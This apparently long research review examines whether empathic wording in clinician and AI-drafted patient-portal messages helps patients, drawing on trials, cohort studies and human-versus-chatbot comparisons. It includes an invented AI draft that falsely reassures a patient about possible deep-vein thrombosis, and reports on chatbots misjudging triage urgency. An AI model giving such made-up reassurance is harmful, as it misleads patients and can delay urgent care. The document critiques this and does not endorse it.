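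After three weeks, 28% of patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% in the limited group and 62% in the augmented group. About one more patient got relief for every five or six who had the warmer, augmented treatment instead of the limited one. On a 500-point symptom scale, where an improvement of 50 points reliably indicates that a patient is better, the augmented group improved by 82 points and the limited group by 42. The results at six weeks were similar.

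The four acupuncturists had 20 hours of training in the two roles. Observers who rated a sample of videotaped sessions found that 97% followed the protocol. Kaptchuk and colleagues do not report what the acupuncturists felt, and some of what they did may have been surface acting. The trial is reasonable evidence that rehearsed concern can relieve symptoms, but it doesn't show that attention is unnecessary. An acupuncturist can recite a sympathetic line without paying attention, but has to listen to repeat a patient's words or ask for clarification. Montemayor and colleagues could fairly cite the result in support of their position.

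The trial also can't show how much the sympathetic words contributed, because the augmented group had at least 40 more minutes of conversation and a practitioner who predicted success. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* describes the script as a mixture of warmth and competence, with the claim of experience and the thoughtful pause both part of the competence. The limited group met a practitioner who had been told not to talk to them, which is colder treatment than most clinics give. By six weeks the two groups no longer had the same faith in the treatment, as 84% of the augmented group but only 56% of the limited group believed that their acupuncture was genuine. Patients reported all the outcomes themselves, which was hard to avoid because no objective measure of the illness's severity existed.

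Time with the clinician may well account for most of the benefit in Kaptchuk's trial. Kelley and colleagues accepted only trials in which both groups had visits of equal length, and Kaptchuk's is not among their 13. They did accept the British acupuncture trial at the bottom of the table, in which three acupuncturists treated 279 people with osteoarthritis and, in one group, withheld empathy and kept talk to a minimum. The warmer consultations did not reduce pain, and the small difference, which favored the other group, could easily have been chance. Two trials of different diseases can't settle whether warmth itself helps, but the failure of the most similar trial to reproduce Kaptchuk's result weakens the case for citing it in support of kind wording.

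### Forty seconds on video

An older experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of the words. In *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?*, Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues (1999) showed a video of a doctor explaining treatment options for breast cancer to 210 women, of whom 123 had survived the disease and 87 had never had cancer. Half saw a standard version. The other half saw the same consultation with two short segments added, about 40 seconds in total, in which the doctor acknowledged how hard the situation was and offered support.

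The women who saw the longer version rated the doctor as warmer and more caring. They were also less anxious afterwards, averaging 40 on a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, compared with 45 for the others. Both videos made viewers more anxious than before, so the compassion only limited the increase.

*Compassion*, a review of the healthcare literature, reports that the doctor's empathy did not help the women remember what the doctor had said or change which treatment they said they would choose. The viewers became calmer without deciding differently, which is good news for anyone who worries about over-reassurance. But they were choosing between treatments for a cancer that the doctor on the screen had already described. A patient with a sore calf has to decide whether to see a doctor at all, and calm might affect that decision more.

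The women were also imagining themselves as the patient. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research*, a review of studies that use such stand-ins, warns that findings are hard to generalise to real consultations because people watching a video don't interact with the doctor. This is less of a drawback for portal messages, which are also one-way when they arrive. The same review describes an experiment in which 40 healthy women watched a doctor present mammogram results in a worried or unworried way. The worried delivery left them more anxious and they remembered less of it, so a doctor's real concern can evidently do some harm when it shows as alarm.

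This research measures how patients feel after a kind encounter more often than what they do. One exception in the *Compassion* review is a Canadian trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, in which trained student volunteers kept homeless patients company in an emergency department. These patients were more satisfied than those who had the usual care, and hospital records showed that they made fewer repeat visits. Sympathy alone may not explain these results, because the volunteers also gave their time, and the drop in visits is an improvement only if the patients didn't need that care.

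### Patients whose doctors seem empathic

Cohort studies measure the empathy clinicians already show and compare their patients' health, without assigning patients to more or less empathic clinicians. This makes them a weaker design than trials, but they have produced more striking claims. Howick, Mittoo and colleagues (2020) note in *A price tag on clinical empathy?* that observational studies have linked empathic care to benefits as large as lower mortality, while trials suggest less pain, more satisfaction and better quality of life.

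*Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (Hojat, Louis and colleagues, 2011), probably the best-known cohort study, compared the records of 891 patients with the self-rated empathy of their 29 family doctors on the Jefferson scale. Among patients of high-scoring doctors, 56% had good control of their blood sugar, compared with 40% among patients of low-scoring doctors. Blood sugar control was measured with a blood test, so patients' fondness for their doctors can't have biased the measurement.

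The study of 29 doctors could still mislead through confounding, where a third factor affects both empathy and health. A doctor with a manageable workload may find it easier both to be empathic and to adjust a patient's insulin on time. Patients who look after themselves may seek out doctors they get on with. With so few doctors, a few unusually well-run or badly run practices could account for much of the gap.

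Licciardone and colleagues (2024), in *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, followed 1,470 adults with chronic low back pain for a year and asked them to rate their doctors on the CARE measure. Patients who considered their doctor very empathic reported average pain of 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the rest. However, the pain may have influenced the empathy ratings. Someone whose back is improving is likely to feel kindly towards the doctor, and someone still in pain after months of appointments may well conclude that the doctor never listened. Low mood could also lead patients to report more pain and rate their doctor as less empathic.

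Even if empathy caused the entire difference, its effect would be 0.4 points, which is close to what Howick and colleagues found in the pain trials and again too small to be clinically relevant for an individual patient. Licciardone and colleagues also reported that empathy was associated with better outcomes than opioids or back surgery were. This doesn't show that empathy works better than those treatments, because doctors tend to reserve opioids and surgery for the patients who are doing worst.

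Empathy ratings would be more convincing if patients gave them before they could have recovered. *Placebos as a Source of Agency* cites research on the common cold in which patients who rated their practitioner highly for empathy had shorter, milder colds and a stronger immune response. The stronger immune response is harder to explain by gratitude, but patients who were less ill or more cheerful from the start might have given higher ratings anyway.

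### From the consulting room to the inbox

None of these trials tested a written reply, and Bishop and colleagues excluded patients who consulted only in writing. A consultation provides non-verbal cues, which a message lacks, as well as the clinician's time, often an examination and usually some plan for follow-up. In a text exchange, wording and sequence have to convey almost all of the empathy, as *Unlikely Storyteller* points out. The two training programmes with the largest effects in the table both taught friendliness, active listening, and gestures and facial expressions. Of these, a portal reply can convey only friendliness and perhaps some active listening.

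Telephone consultations fall between face-to-face visits and written messages. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, a 2026 study, compared patients who gave their GP high and low empathy scores. After adjustment for other differences, those who gave high scores had about six times the odds of feeling able to cope with their condition, both on the phone and face to face. Sight and touch may therefore matter less than expected. However, the study measured empathy and outcomes at the same time, so it has the same weakness as the back pain cohort. In face-to-face visits, the odds of being satisfied were 36 times higher among patients who gave high empathy scores, which suggests that the two questionnaires measured much the same thing. Unlike a written message, a telephone call also lets the patient hear the GP's voice and interrupt.

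Researchers have proposed several ways in which empathy could improve health, and they would not all suffer equally from the move to text.

Fuller disclosure probably suffers most in messages, because it relies on quick back-and-forth. The 2026 review of empathy training describes a Belgian trial that taught nurses to use more emotional language. Three months later their patients were expressing more emotion, although the effects were weaker in real interviews than in simulated ones. Wording alone might have a similar effect in a message, but only if the message invites an answer and somebody reads that answer. "This must be worrying" is an easy way to end a reply, but asking "Is the leg swollen, and have you ever had a clot?" gets the clinician information that could change the advice.

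Empathy is more likely to increase trust, at least when the patient already knows the clinician. In *Exploring patient views of empathic optimistic communication for osteoarthritis in primary care*, patients who watched filmed consultations said that an empathic manner and signs of knowledge and respect would help them trust the clinician. Whether trust then improves health is less certain. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) pooled 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust and how patients rated their own health, but practically none between trust and objective measures such as test results. Patients with more trust were also happier with their care.

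The third mechanism is adherence, meaning that patients follow advice more closely when it comes from someone who seems to care. The trials offer little direct support for it. Kelley and colleagues excluded studies that measured only adherence, because following advice isn't itself an improvement in health. In the EMPathicO trial, patients of trained and untrained practitioners reported the same average intention to follow the advice. Written messages have an advantage here because a patient can reread "come in today" an hour later. The women who watched the breast cancer videos couldn't go back to what was said, and extra compassion didn't make up for that. A draft loses some of this advantage if the instruction is hard to find among six kind sentences.

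Of the ways a clinician's empathy might help patients, raising their expectations would carry over best to machine-written messages. A sentence such as "this usually settles within a week" needs no voice or face, and the trials suggest that hopeful messages do more than empathic ones. Howick and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 on pain and other psychological outcomes when clinicians encouraged patients to expect a benefit, more than twice the effect for empathy. Who delivers the message may still matter. In *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale*, placebos worked only when an experimenter gave a reason for them and was also friendly, trustworthy and empathetic.

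Encouragement of this kind is safest when someone has already ruled out the dangerous causes. Before the acupuncturists in Kaptchuk's Boston trial promised patients a good result, a gastroenterologist had confirmed the bowel diagnosis, and the trial had excluded people with unexplained weight loss, fever or blood in the stool. If a patient writes to her clinic about a sore calf that nobody has examined, the same encouragement that eased symptoms in the trial could lead her to wait until Monday to seek care.

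## Studies of reassurance, optimism and patient satisfaction

A clinician answering a worried patient's message can soothe her or give her good reason to be calm. Researchers have tried to find out which does more good.

### Comfort and explanation

Clinicians give affective reassurance when they soothe a patient and build rapport by being warm, responding to signs of distress, and perhaps saying something general like "I don't think you should worry". They give cognitive reassurance when they explain what is probably causing the symptoms, which serious diseases they have ruled out, what is likely to happen next and what to watch for. *Cognitive and affective reassurance and patient outcomes in primary care* (Pincus, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reviewed how each kind relates to patients' later health.

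They were testing an idea from Coia and Morley, who thought that comfort works fast but wears off. When the pain comes back, the doctor isn't there and the patient has learned nothing that would help. Coia and Morley also thought that comfort keeps patients from taking in explanations, because someone who already feels better has little reason to work through the details. If they are right, opening a message with several kind sentences could make a patient less likely to take in the explanation that follows.

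Pincus and colleagues found 16 cohort studies that had measured both kinds of reassurance, explanation and comfort. Patients who received more explanation were more satisfied, less concerned or better able to cope straight after the visit in eight studies, improved more in their symptoms in seven, and used less health care afterwards in three. Patients who received more comfort were sometimes more satisfied and sometimes less, and in three of the better studies they had worse symptoms later or improved less.

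Doctors may simply comfort the patients who look worst. Two of those three studies adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start, and the third found no link between patients' initial pain and how the doctor talked. These checks reduce the concern, but a doctor can sense trouble that a questionnaire misses.

Later research is more favourable to comforting patients. *The Impact of Reassurance on Musculoskeletal (MSK) Pain*, a qualitative review, found stronger evidence for the benefits of reassurance than for its harms, and *The association between patients’ expectations and experiences* linked emotionally supportive consultations to lower anxiety. In *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, Holt, Mansell and colleagues (2017) asked 318 British patients how much general reassurance, such as hearing that everything would be fine, and how much explanation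 their GP had given them. Patients who remembered more of either had slightly less pain three months later, but neither predicted disability after adjustment for other differences.

Holt and colleagues found that among patients who were already anxious, low or fearful about their backs, general reassurance was associated with more depression three months later. This result is uncertain because only 142 people returned the second questionnaire, and the association disappeared when the researchers estimated the missing answers. A more reliable finding is that the reassurance patients remembered accounted for 69% of the variation in their satisfaction, but only 1 to 8% of the variation in pain, disability and mood three months later.

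The evidence that explanation helps is decent, but the evidence that comfort hurts is only weak. Holt and colleagues excluded anyone with signs of serious disease, and Pincus and colleagues were mainly interested in pain that needed no further tests. Such patients usually had good reason to be calm, so these studies can't show what happens when a doctor comforts someone who ought to be worried, as may be true of the calf patient.

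In 2013, Rolfe and Burton pooled 14 randomised trials of tests for symptoms that were unlikely to mean anything serious. The tests made little difference to patients' worry or anxiety, and symptoms were just as likely to persist, but patients who had been tested went back to the doctor a little less. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn’t reassuring after all* (2013), doctors would have to test 16 to 26 people to avoid one later visit, at a cost one commentator put at $4,000 to $16,000.

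Explanation may reassure patients about as well for less money. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes a review by Traeger and colleagues in which practitioners had to educate 17 patients with back pain to prevent one visit. But in *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a pilot trial at a chest pain clinic, having a nurse go over information that patients already had in a pamphlet did not significantly improve their reassurance.

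None of this is a reason to skip the calf patient's ultrasound. TheNNT's *Diagnostic Testing in Low Pretest Probability Patients for Patient Reassurance* points out that the patients in Rolfe and Burton's trials had only about a 0.5 to 3% chance of serious disease. Her scan is meant to find a clot if there is one. The trials are more relevant to the message she gets after a normal scan. "Good news, everything looks fine!" may leave her wondering why her leg still hurts.

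### Liking a message and being well served by it

Weeks and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012 that patients with advanced cancer who rated their doctor's communication more highly were more likely to misunderstand whether chemotherapy could cure them. Perhaps doctors who were vague about the prognosis seemed to communicate better than those who spelled it out. Or hopeful patients may both give higher ratings and be less willing to believe that a treatment can't cure them.

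Newer studies fit either explanation. *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity* followed 986 patients, 74% of whom were wrong about whether their treatment could cure them. Patients who expected to live longer and better were more satisfied with their oncologists. In *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, people starting chemotherapy rated communication highly overall, yet more than 80% of those whose treatment was only palliative thought it might cure them.

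An experiment by Tanco and colleagues (2015) avoids the problem of hopeful patients because the same people judged both messages. *Communication of Bad News to Patients* reports that 100 patients at a supportive care centre watched two videos in which an actor playing a doctor gave bad news to someone with advanced cancer. One doctor was more optimistic, but both made the same number of empathetic statements and held the same posture. On a compassion scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the more optimistic doctor scored 15 and the other 23.

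Patients apparently thought the doctor was kinder when the news was better. This matters for any study that scores messages for empathy, because "it's probably nothing" could score higher than "come in today" even if the kind words around them were identical. The experiment suggests that candour may make a doctor seem less kind, but it doesn't show that patients reward dishonesty, since an optimistic account of bad news can still be true. One clinician in *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations* tried to "dampen down expectations of cure" in osteoarthritis, which is honest but may well have made the clinician seem less warm.

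Fenton and colleagues' 2012 study, the most alarming of these and the hardest to interpret, compared American patients by how satisfied they were with their care. According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, the most satisfied patients went to the emergency department less often, but they had more hospital admissions, higher spending and a higher death rate.

Illness could explain why more satisfied patients are more likely to die, so the association doesn't show that pleasing patients causes deaths. People with serious illnesses see their doctors often and may come to like them, and they are also more likely to die. Adjusting for illness accounts only for the illness that the data record. However, *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, a study of 10,157 American adults, found that people in better health were more satisfied,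 which is the opposite of what the simplest version of this explanation predicts. But people with higher medical spending were also more satisfied, and high spending may be a sign of illness that people's own reports of their health don't capture.

Studies of hospitals often point the other way. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites research in which major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher satisfaction ratings, with much of the saving coming from care after discharge and fewer readmissions. Good management can itself make patients more satisfied. Satisfaction reflects so many things that it may accompany better care in one setting and worse care in another. Tanco's experiment is better evidence about comfort in particular, though it measured only how patients judged a doctor on a screen.

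### What models leave out, and when they raise the alarm

Patients can't rate a message lower for leaving out a warning they don't know is missing, so researchers have to compare machine text with what clinicians would say. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using primary care messages and three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. They used a classifier to estimate how many replies contained each kind of content.

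| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models with a basic prompt | Models trained on past replies | Models trained to cover each kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| What to do if things change | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

With a basic prompt, the models assessed the patient's problem in nine replies out of ten and hardly ever asked a question first. A draft that explains why calves get sore on planes, without asking whether this calf is swollen, fits that pattern. The models included backup plans almost as often as the clinicians did, which isn't very often. Some clinicians told Seegmiller and colleagues that such plans burden patients more than they help. Models trained on 144,000 past conversations kept the empathy and almost stopped giving backup plans.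 (The clinicians' column also includes replies that paid experts wrote with guidance and without the usual time pressure, so everyday replies may contain fewer questions and plans.)

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested triage directly by asking chatbots how soon a person needed care in 112 invented psychiatric cases, from routine to emergency. The chatbots understated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Their explanations often mentioned that the person was getting much worse, but then cited the absence of a classic warning sign such as active suicidal intent. A model could make the same mistake about the calf by noting the flight and the pain but relying on the absence of swelling.

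Needless alarm was far more common. Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, including every error on cases that weren't emergencies. When someone needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only about a fifth of the time. A person sent to an emergency department instead may lose a night's sleep, face a large bill, and be slower to mention the problem next time. A system that is too cautious on average can evidently still miss an emergency that doesn't look like one.

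The measured error rate also depends heavily on how the test works. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six models 60 published cases. The benchmark labelled four as clear emergencies, two of them asthma attacks and two a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an exam format, the models understated the emergencies 17% of the time. Given messages written the way patients write, they did so 50% of the time when they answered in ordinary prose and 21% when they had to answer with a single letter.

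Most of the apparent failures in prose were less alarming than the 50% figure suggests. The models typically told the patient to get care that day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high, but the graders scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made the urgent step depend on something the patient had to check or report. There were 170 judgements of "too urgent" and 137 of "not urgent enough". The models clearly tended to overstate urgency when a message included measurements or test results, and tended slightly to understate it when a message described only symptoms, as the calf message does.

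These results apply only partly to drafts that a clinician reviews. The psychiatric messages were more than 500 words long and contained every fact needed for the decision, while a real patient may write two sentences. Companies have also released stronger models since. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, so patients rarely received a draft unchanged.

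Advice that may need a follow-up is riskier in a portal than in a chat, though. "Go to the emergency department if the reading is high" is reasonable in a chat, where the patient can report the reading a minute later and get a new answer, but her reply to a portal message may sit in an inbox until the next day.

The closest evidence on which errors reviewers miss comes from a Stanford study, *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which used a model to look for errors in the drafts for 1,570 real messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. The clinicians were evidently rejecting many bad drafts, such as ones with the wrong name or an incomplete answer. But failing to direct the patient to more urgent care and omitting advice about when to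 seek help were both slightly more common in the drafts they used.

Those differences were about one percentage point or less, which in 132 drafts might mean one or two messages. The model that looked for errors also matched a physician's labels exactly on only half of a 100-message sample. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a missing warning isn't visible on the screen the way a wrong name is. Shan Chen and colleagues' 2024 simulation with oncologists, in which the most harmful drafts mostly misjudged urgency, also suggests that this is the error to look for. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* advises clinicians to take particular care with urgency and warning symptoms when they review drafts.

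### The calf message, rewritten

Here is an invented draft for the patient with the sore calf. The sentence in bold does the harm.

> I'm so sorry your calf is sore after such a long trip. Muscles often stiffen when we sit still for hours, so a sore calf after a flight is very common. **Since you haven't noticed any swelling or redness, this is very unlikely to be serious, so please try not to worry.** Gentle stretching and a warm bath should ease it. If it still hurts in a week, we'd be happy to see you.

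The patient's two-sentence message didn't mention swelling, but the draft responds as if an examination had found none. This sounds like cognitive reassurance because it gives a reason, but the reason is made up. It also makes the rest of the message seem sensible, since waiting a week is fine if a clot is very unlikely. Deleting the bold sentence wouldn't be enough, because the patient would still have nothing to do except stretch.

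A clinician could rewrite it like this:

> I'm sorry your calf is sore, and I'm glad you asked about it. It may only be a strained muscle, but pain after a long flight can also come from a blood clot, and I can't tell which without examining you. Please call the office now so we can see you and scan the leg today. If you get chest pain or trouble breathing, call 911 and don't wait for us. I know this is worrying. Dana, our triage nurse, is expecting your call and will phone you at noon if she hasn't heard from you.

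The rewrite keeps the sympathy, leaves out the promise that nothing is wrong, and adds what doctors call safety-netting. *Governing the attention dividend* describes this as telling patients what remains uncertain, which symptoms should bring them back and when, and who is responsible for following up. It argues that "the safety lies in the follow-up, not in the tone". The sentence about Dana is a good example, because a model can easily write it but somebody at the clinic has to ask Dana first.

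The new message will probably frighten the patient more than the old one. That is appropriate, given what the clinic knows.

### Why warmth and false comfort travel together

The rewrite is kind without being falsely comforting, and some evidence suggests that this approach works more generally. Seegmiller and colleagues' last group of models wrote the most empathetic replies and also asked far more questions than the models with a basic prompt. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* explains that researchers now distinguish building a relationship from generic reassurance, such as "everything will be fine". Only generic reassurance involves a claim about the patient's health that could be false.

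Patients also seem to find compassion in things other than good news. *Machine Learning to Identify Physician Actions Associated with Patient Experience of Compassion* surveyed 1,025 emergency patients and found that listening carefully was the behaviour most strongly linked to a doctor's perceived compassion. In a video experiment, *Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects through clinicians’ nocebo information*, a doctor's promise of continuing support made viewers more satisfied and more trusting, but no less anxious. It also led them to expect milder side effects, so even a plain promise of support can change how someone judges a danger.

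In practice, warmth and false comfort often occur together because the writer knows little. Honest cognitive reassurance needs facts, such as a normal scan or at least an answer about swelling. A model replying to a two-sentence message with only a short extract from the chart may have no such facts, but it can still write something soothing. An instruction to stay positive, like UW Health's, may make false comfort more likely, because a model can follow it either by being kind or by making the news sound better than it is. Warmth training, which makes a model sound friendlier, may add to the problem.

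The people who judge the drafts may then reinforce the habit unintentionally. If they resemble Tanco's patients, they will rate a message as somewhat more compassionate when it has better news. In the Stanford data, clinicians were less likely to use drafts that lacked empathy, but they showed no sign of avoiding drafts that failed to send a patient for urgent care. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians scored drafts for 51 messages. Their agreement was 0.61 on empathy but only 0.25 on correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The low figure for correctness may partly reflect a lack of really bad drafts. But a clinic that used such scores to improve its prompts would get a fairly clear signal about empathy and a much noisier one about correctness, such as whether the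 calf patient should come in today.

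## Studies in which raters compare machine and clinician messages

The belief that machines write kinder medical messages than doctors do comes mostly from studies in which people read and score both. The first influential study used questions from Reddit and came out in April 2023, the month Epic announced its drafting pilot.

### 195 questions from a forum

For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a forum where volunteers answer medical questions from the public. They kept only answers from doctors, whose credentials the forum's moderators check. They pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, then running on GPT-3.5, and saved the reply. They couldn't use messages from a hospital because ChatGPT did not yet comply with American privacy rules for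 health records.

Three health professionals read each question with both replies, in random order and without labels. They chose the better reply and scored each one for quality and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided", on a scale from 1 to 5. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 79% of 585 evaluations. When the three raters' scores were averaged, 45.1% of the chatbot's replies scored at least 4 for empathy, where 4 means "empathetic", compared with 4.6% of the doctors' replies. Most of the chatbot's replies therefore also fell short of "empathetic".

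All the raters in the study by Ayers and colleagues were also authors of the paper, so they presumably knew what it was testing. The team removed giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", but the chatbot's replies averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so a rater could often have guessed which was which. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of questions about medicines, raters recognised at least 98.6% of the chatbot's replies. Readers in other studies were much worse at this, so hiding who wrote a reply probably works in some studies and fails in others. When it fails, it's hard to know whether this would raise or lower the scores, because lay readers tend to mark a message down when they believe a machine wrote it, but researchers who expect the machine to do well might mark it up.

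In one published example, someone who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. The doctor wrote that many people swallow such things without trouble, and advised going to an emergency room and mentioning the toothpick if a stomach ache developed. The chatbot also advised getting help for symptoms, at greater length, but added that without symptoms "it is safe to assume that the toothpick has passed". Nobody could know that from a forum post, and the same reply had just explained that a toothpick can puncture the gut. The raters gave the chatbot 4.67 for quality and 4.33 for empathy, and gave the doctor 3.33 and 2.00.

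The other example concerned a blow to the head. The doctor replied with a bare list of warning signs and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The raters scored this reply slightly higher for quality than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot's. These are only two of the 195 exchanges, but they make it plausible that raters can prefer a reply for its warmth or length rather than its information.

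### What a difference of 0.87 means

Howcroft and colleagues searched for all comparisons of this kind up to November 2024 and found 15 studies. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the human professionals. A slightly different set of 13 studies had data suitable for pooling, which gave a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of the chatbots (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

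As in the trials of empathic clinicians, this number is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If both sets of scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve and are equally spread out, one can convert it into the chance that a randomly chosen machine reply outscores a randomly chosen human one, which is easier to picture.

1. Measured in standard deviations, the machine average is 0.87 above the human average.
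2. Draw one reply of each kind and subtract the human score from the machine score. Over many draws, this difference averages 0.87.
3. The standard deviation of the difference is √2, or about 1.41, because the variances of the two scores add up (1 + 1 = 2).
4. The machine reply wins whenever the difference is above zero. Zero lies 0.87 ÷ 1.41 = 0.62 standard deviations below the average difference.
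5. In a normal distribution, 73% of values lie above that point.

In a hundred random pairs of one machine reply and one clinician reply, the machine's reply would score higher in about 73 (confidence interval 65 to 80). If there were no real difference, each would score higher in 50. The estimate of 73 is approximate because scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Howcroft and colleagues also describe the gap as about two points on a ten-point scale.

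The effect of 0.87 in the chatbot studies reflects what readers thought of a piece of text, whereas the 0.18 that Howick and colleagues found in trials of more empathic consultations reflects how patients were doing. A message could score far higher for empathy without easing the patient's pain or anxiety.

The results behind the average also vary widely. The table lists six of the pooled studies, and its last column is calculated in the same way as the 73%.

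| Messages | Who wrote the human replies | Difference in favour of the machine | Chance that the machine reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital in Singapore | Patient relations officers | 2.08 | 93% |
| Health questions on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | Volunteer doctors | 1.91 | 91% |
| Mental health questions on social media | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 | 75% |
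| Portal messages to internal medicine practices | Doctors, nurses and front-line staff | 0.48 | 63% |
| Common questions about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatology questions | Dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |

In the study with the largest effect, patient relations officers, not clinicians, wrote the human replies. Howcroft and colleagues estimate that 97% of the variation between studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance. A rough estimate from their figures for the nine GPT-4 studies puts the effect in a tenth between about 0 and 2.1, so a hospital that ran its own comparison could find anything from no difference to a very large one.

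In a later meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) pooled four studies and got 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60), but three of the four were already in Howcroft and colleagues' pool, so it adds only one new study. That study, on inflammatory bowel disease, found practically no difference in empathy between ChatGPT and specialists (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5). ChatGPT did worse than the specialists on excerpts from longer written exchanges between patient and doctor.

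### Who wrote the replies and who judged them

Doctors on a forum are a weak comparison group. They answer strangers for free, without a chart or any duty to follow up, so they have little reason to write more than the answer. Ruben and colleagues, who reused some of the Reddit replies, warn that these replies probably don't represent how physicians write to their own patients. Six of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review took their questions or the human replies from public forums.

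Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to the records, in only two of the 15 studies. In the study of internal medicine messages, the machine's advantage was about half the average, and in the study of dermatology questions, clinicians scored higher than the machine. Two studies are too few to establish a pattern, but knowing the patient could plausibly help a clinician write a kinder reply.

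The dermatology study, by Reynolds and colleagues, compared dermatologists' replies to 31 real messages with replies from GPT-3.5. Physician raters found the dermatologists significantly more empathetic, and the three lay raters also tended to favour them. In the other study that favoured clinicians, also in dermatology, Li and colleagues had coders count phrases expressing appreciation, acknowledgement or compassion in chat transcripts, rather than give scores. The clinicians used more of these phrases overall, though Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, used more of the compassionate ones. The researchers noted that nobody had told the model to be empathetic. It seems more likely that the design of these two studies gave clinicians a fairer chance than that dermatologists are unusually warm.

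Clinicians also scored about as well as AI for empathy in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study of end-of-life scenarios in intensive care. Thirty health professionals gave high empathy scores to 43% of the explanations that physicians wrote alone, 42% of those that AI wrote alone, and 85% of the AI drafts that a physician had revised.

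Nearly all the studies in the review tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which companies have long since replaced, but newer models have also outscored doctors who reply on forums. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, compared replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with physicians' replies on Reddit. Assessors gave the physicians significantly more negative ratings in nine of ten categories, including empathy. They also gave GPT-5 more negative ratings for empathy than Gemini, so a model's warmth depends on who built it as well as when. As in earlier comparisons, however, the physicians were answering strangers on Reddit.

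Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies all used proxy raters, who were doctors, students, laypeople, or patients with the same disease. The raters' background seems to affect their ratings. In a study of questions about lupus, patients who read the replies in English scored ChatGPT's 1.32 points higher than rheumatologists' on a ten-point scale, while specialists who read them in English saw no clear difference. Among those who read the replies in Chinese, specialists saw a difference but patients did not.

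The scales are also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. One asked, "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", and a cheerful reply could score well on that without showing any understanding. In the only study with a validated scale, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis filled in the CARE measure. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than the neurologists on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest advantage for a machine in the pool. The study used only four questions and CARE was designed for consultations, so this is limited evidence. But it was the most careful measurement, and its result slightly weakens the case for a general machine advantage.

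A high empathy score also doesn't show that a reply is useful or safe. Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT scored highest for empathy, but raters found the doctors' answers more useful and preferred them more often (47% to 35%). In a German study, doctors flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, and patients rated even those highly. This is a reason not to rely on patients' ratings to catch dangerous messages from either ChatGPT or human experts, who gave more harmful advice than ChatGPT did in that study.

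### Messages from real patient portals

Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, came much closer to clinic conditions. They used private messages to three internal medicine practices at NYU Langone Health in New York. Epic's tool had been using GPT-4 to draft replies that staff couldn't see, so each message had both a draft and a reply that someone had written independently. Sixteen primary care doctors, who had volunteered after an email to 1,189 addresses, judged a mixture of the two without knowing which was which.

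The machine drafts had a modest lead over the staff replies. Doctors scored the two about equally for information (3.53 and 3.41 out of 5) and considered similar shares of them usable, but scored the drafts somewhat higher for communication (3.70 against 3.38). Raters could tick "empathetic" as one of the reasons a reply was usable, and did so for 37.2% of the usable drafts and 16.5% of the usable staff replies.

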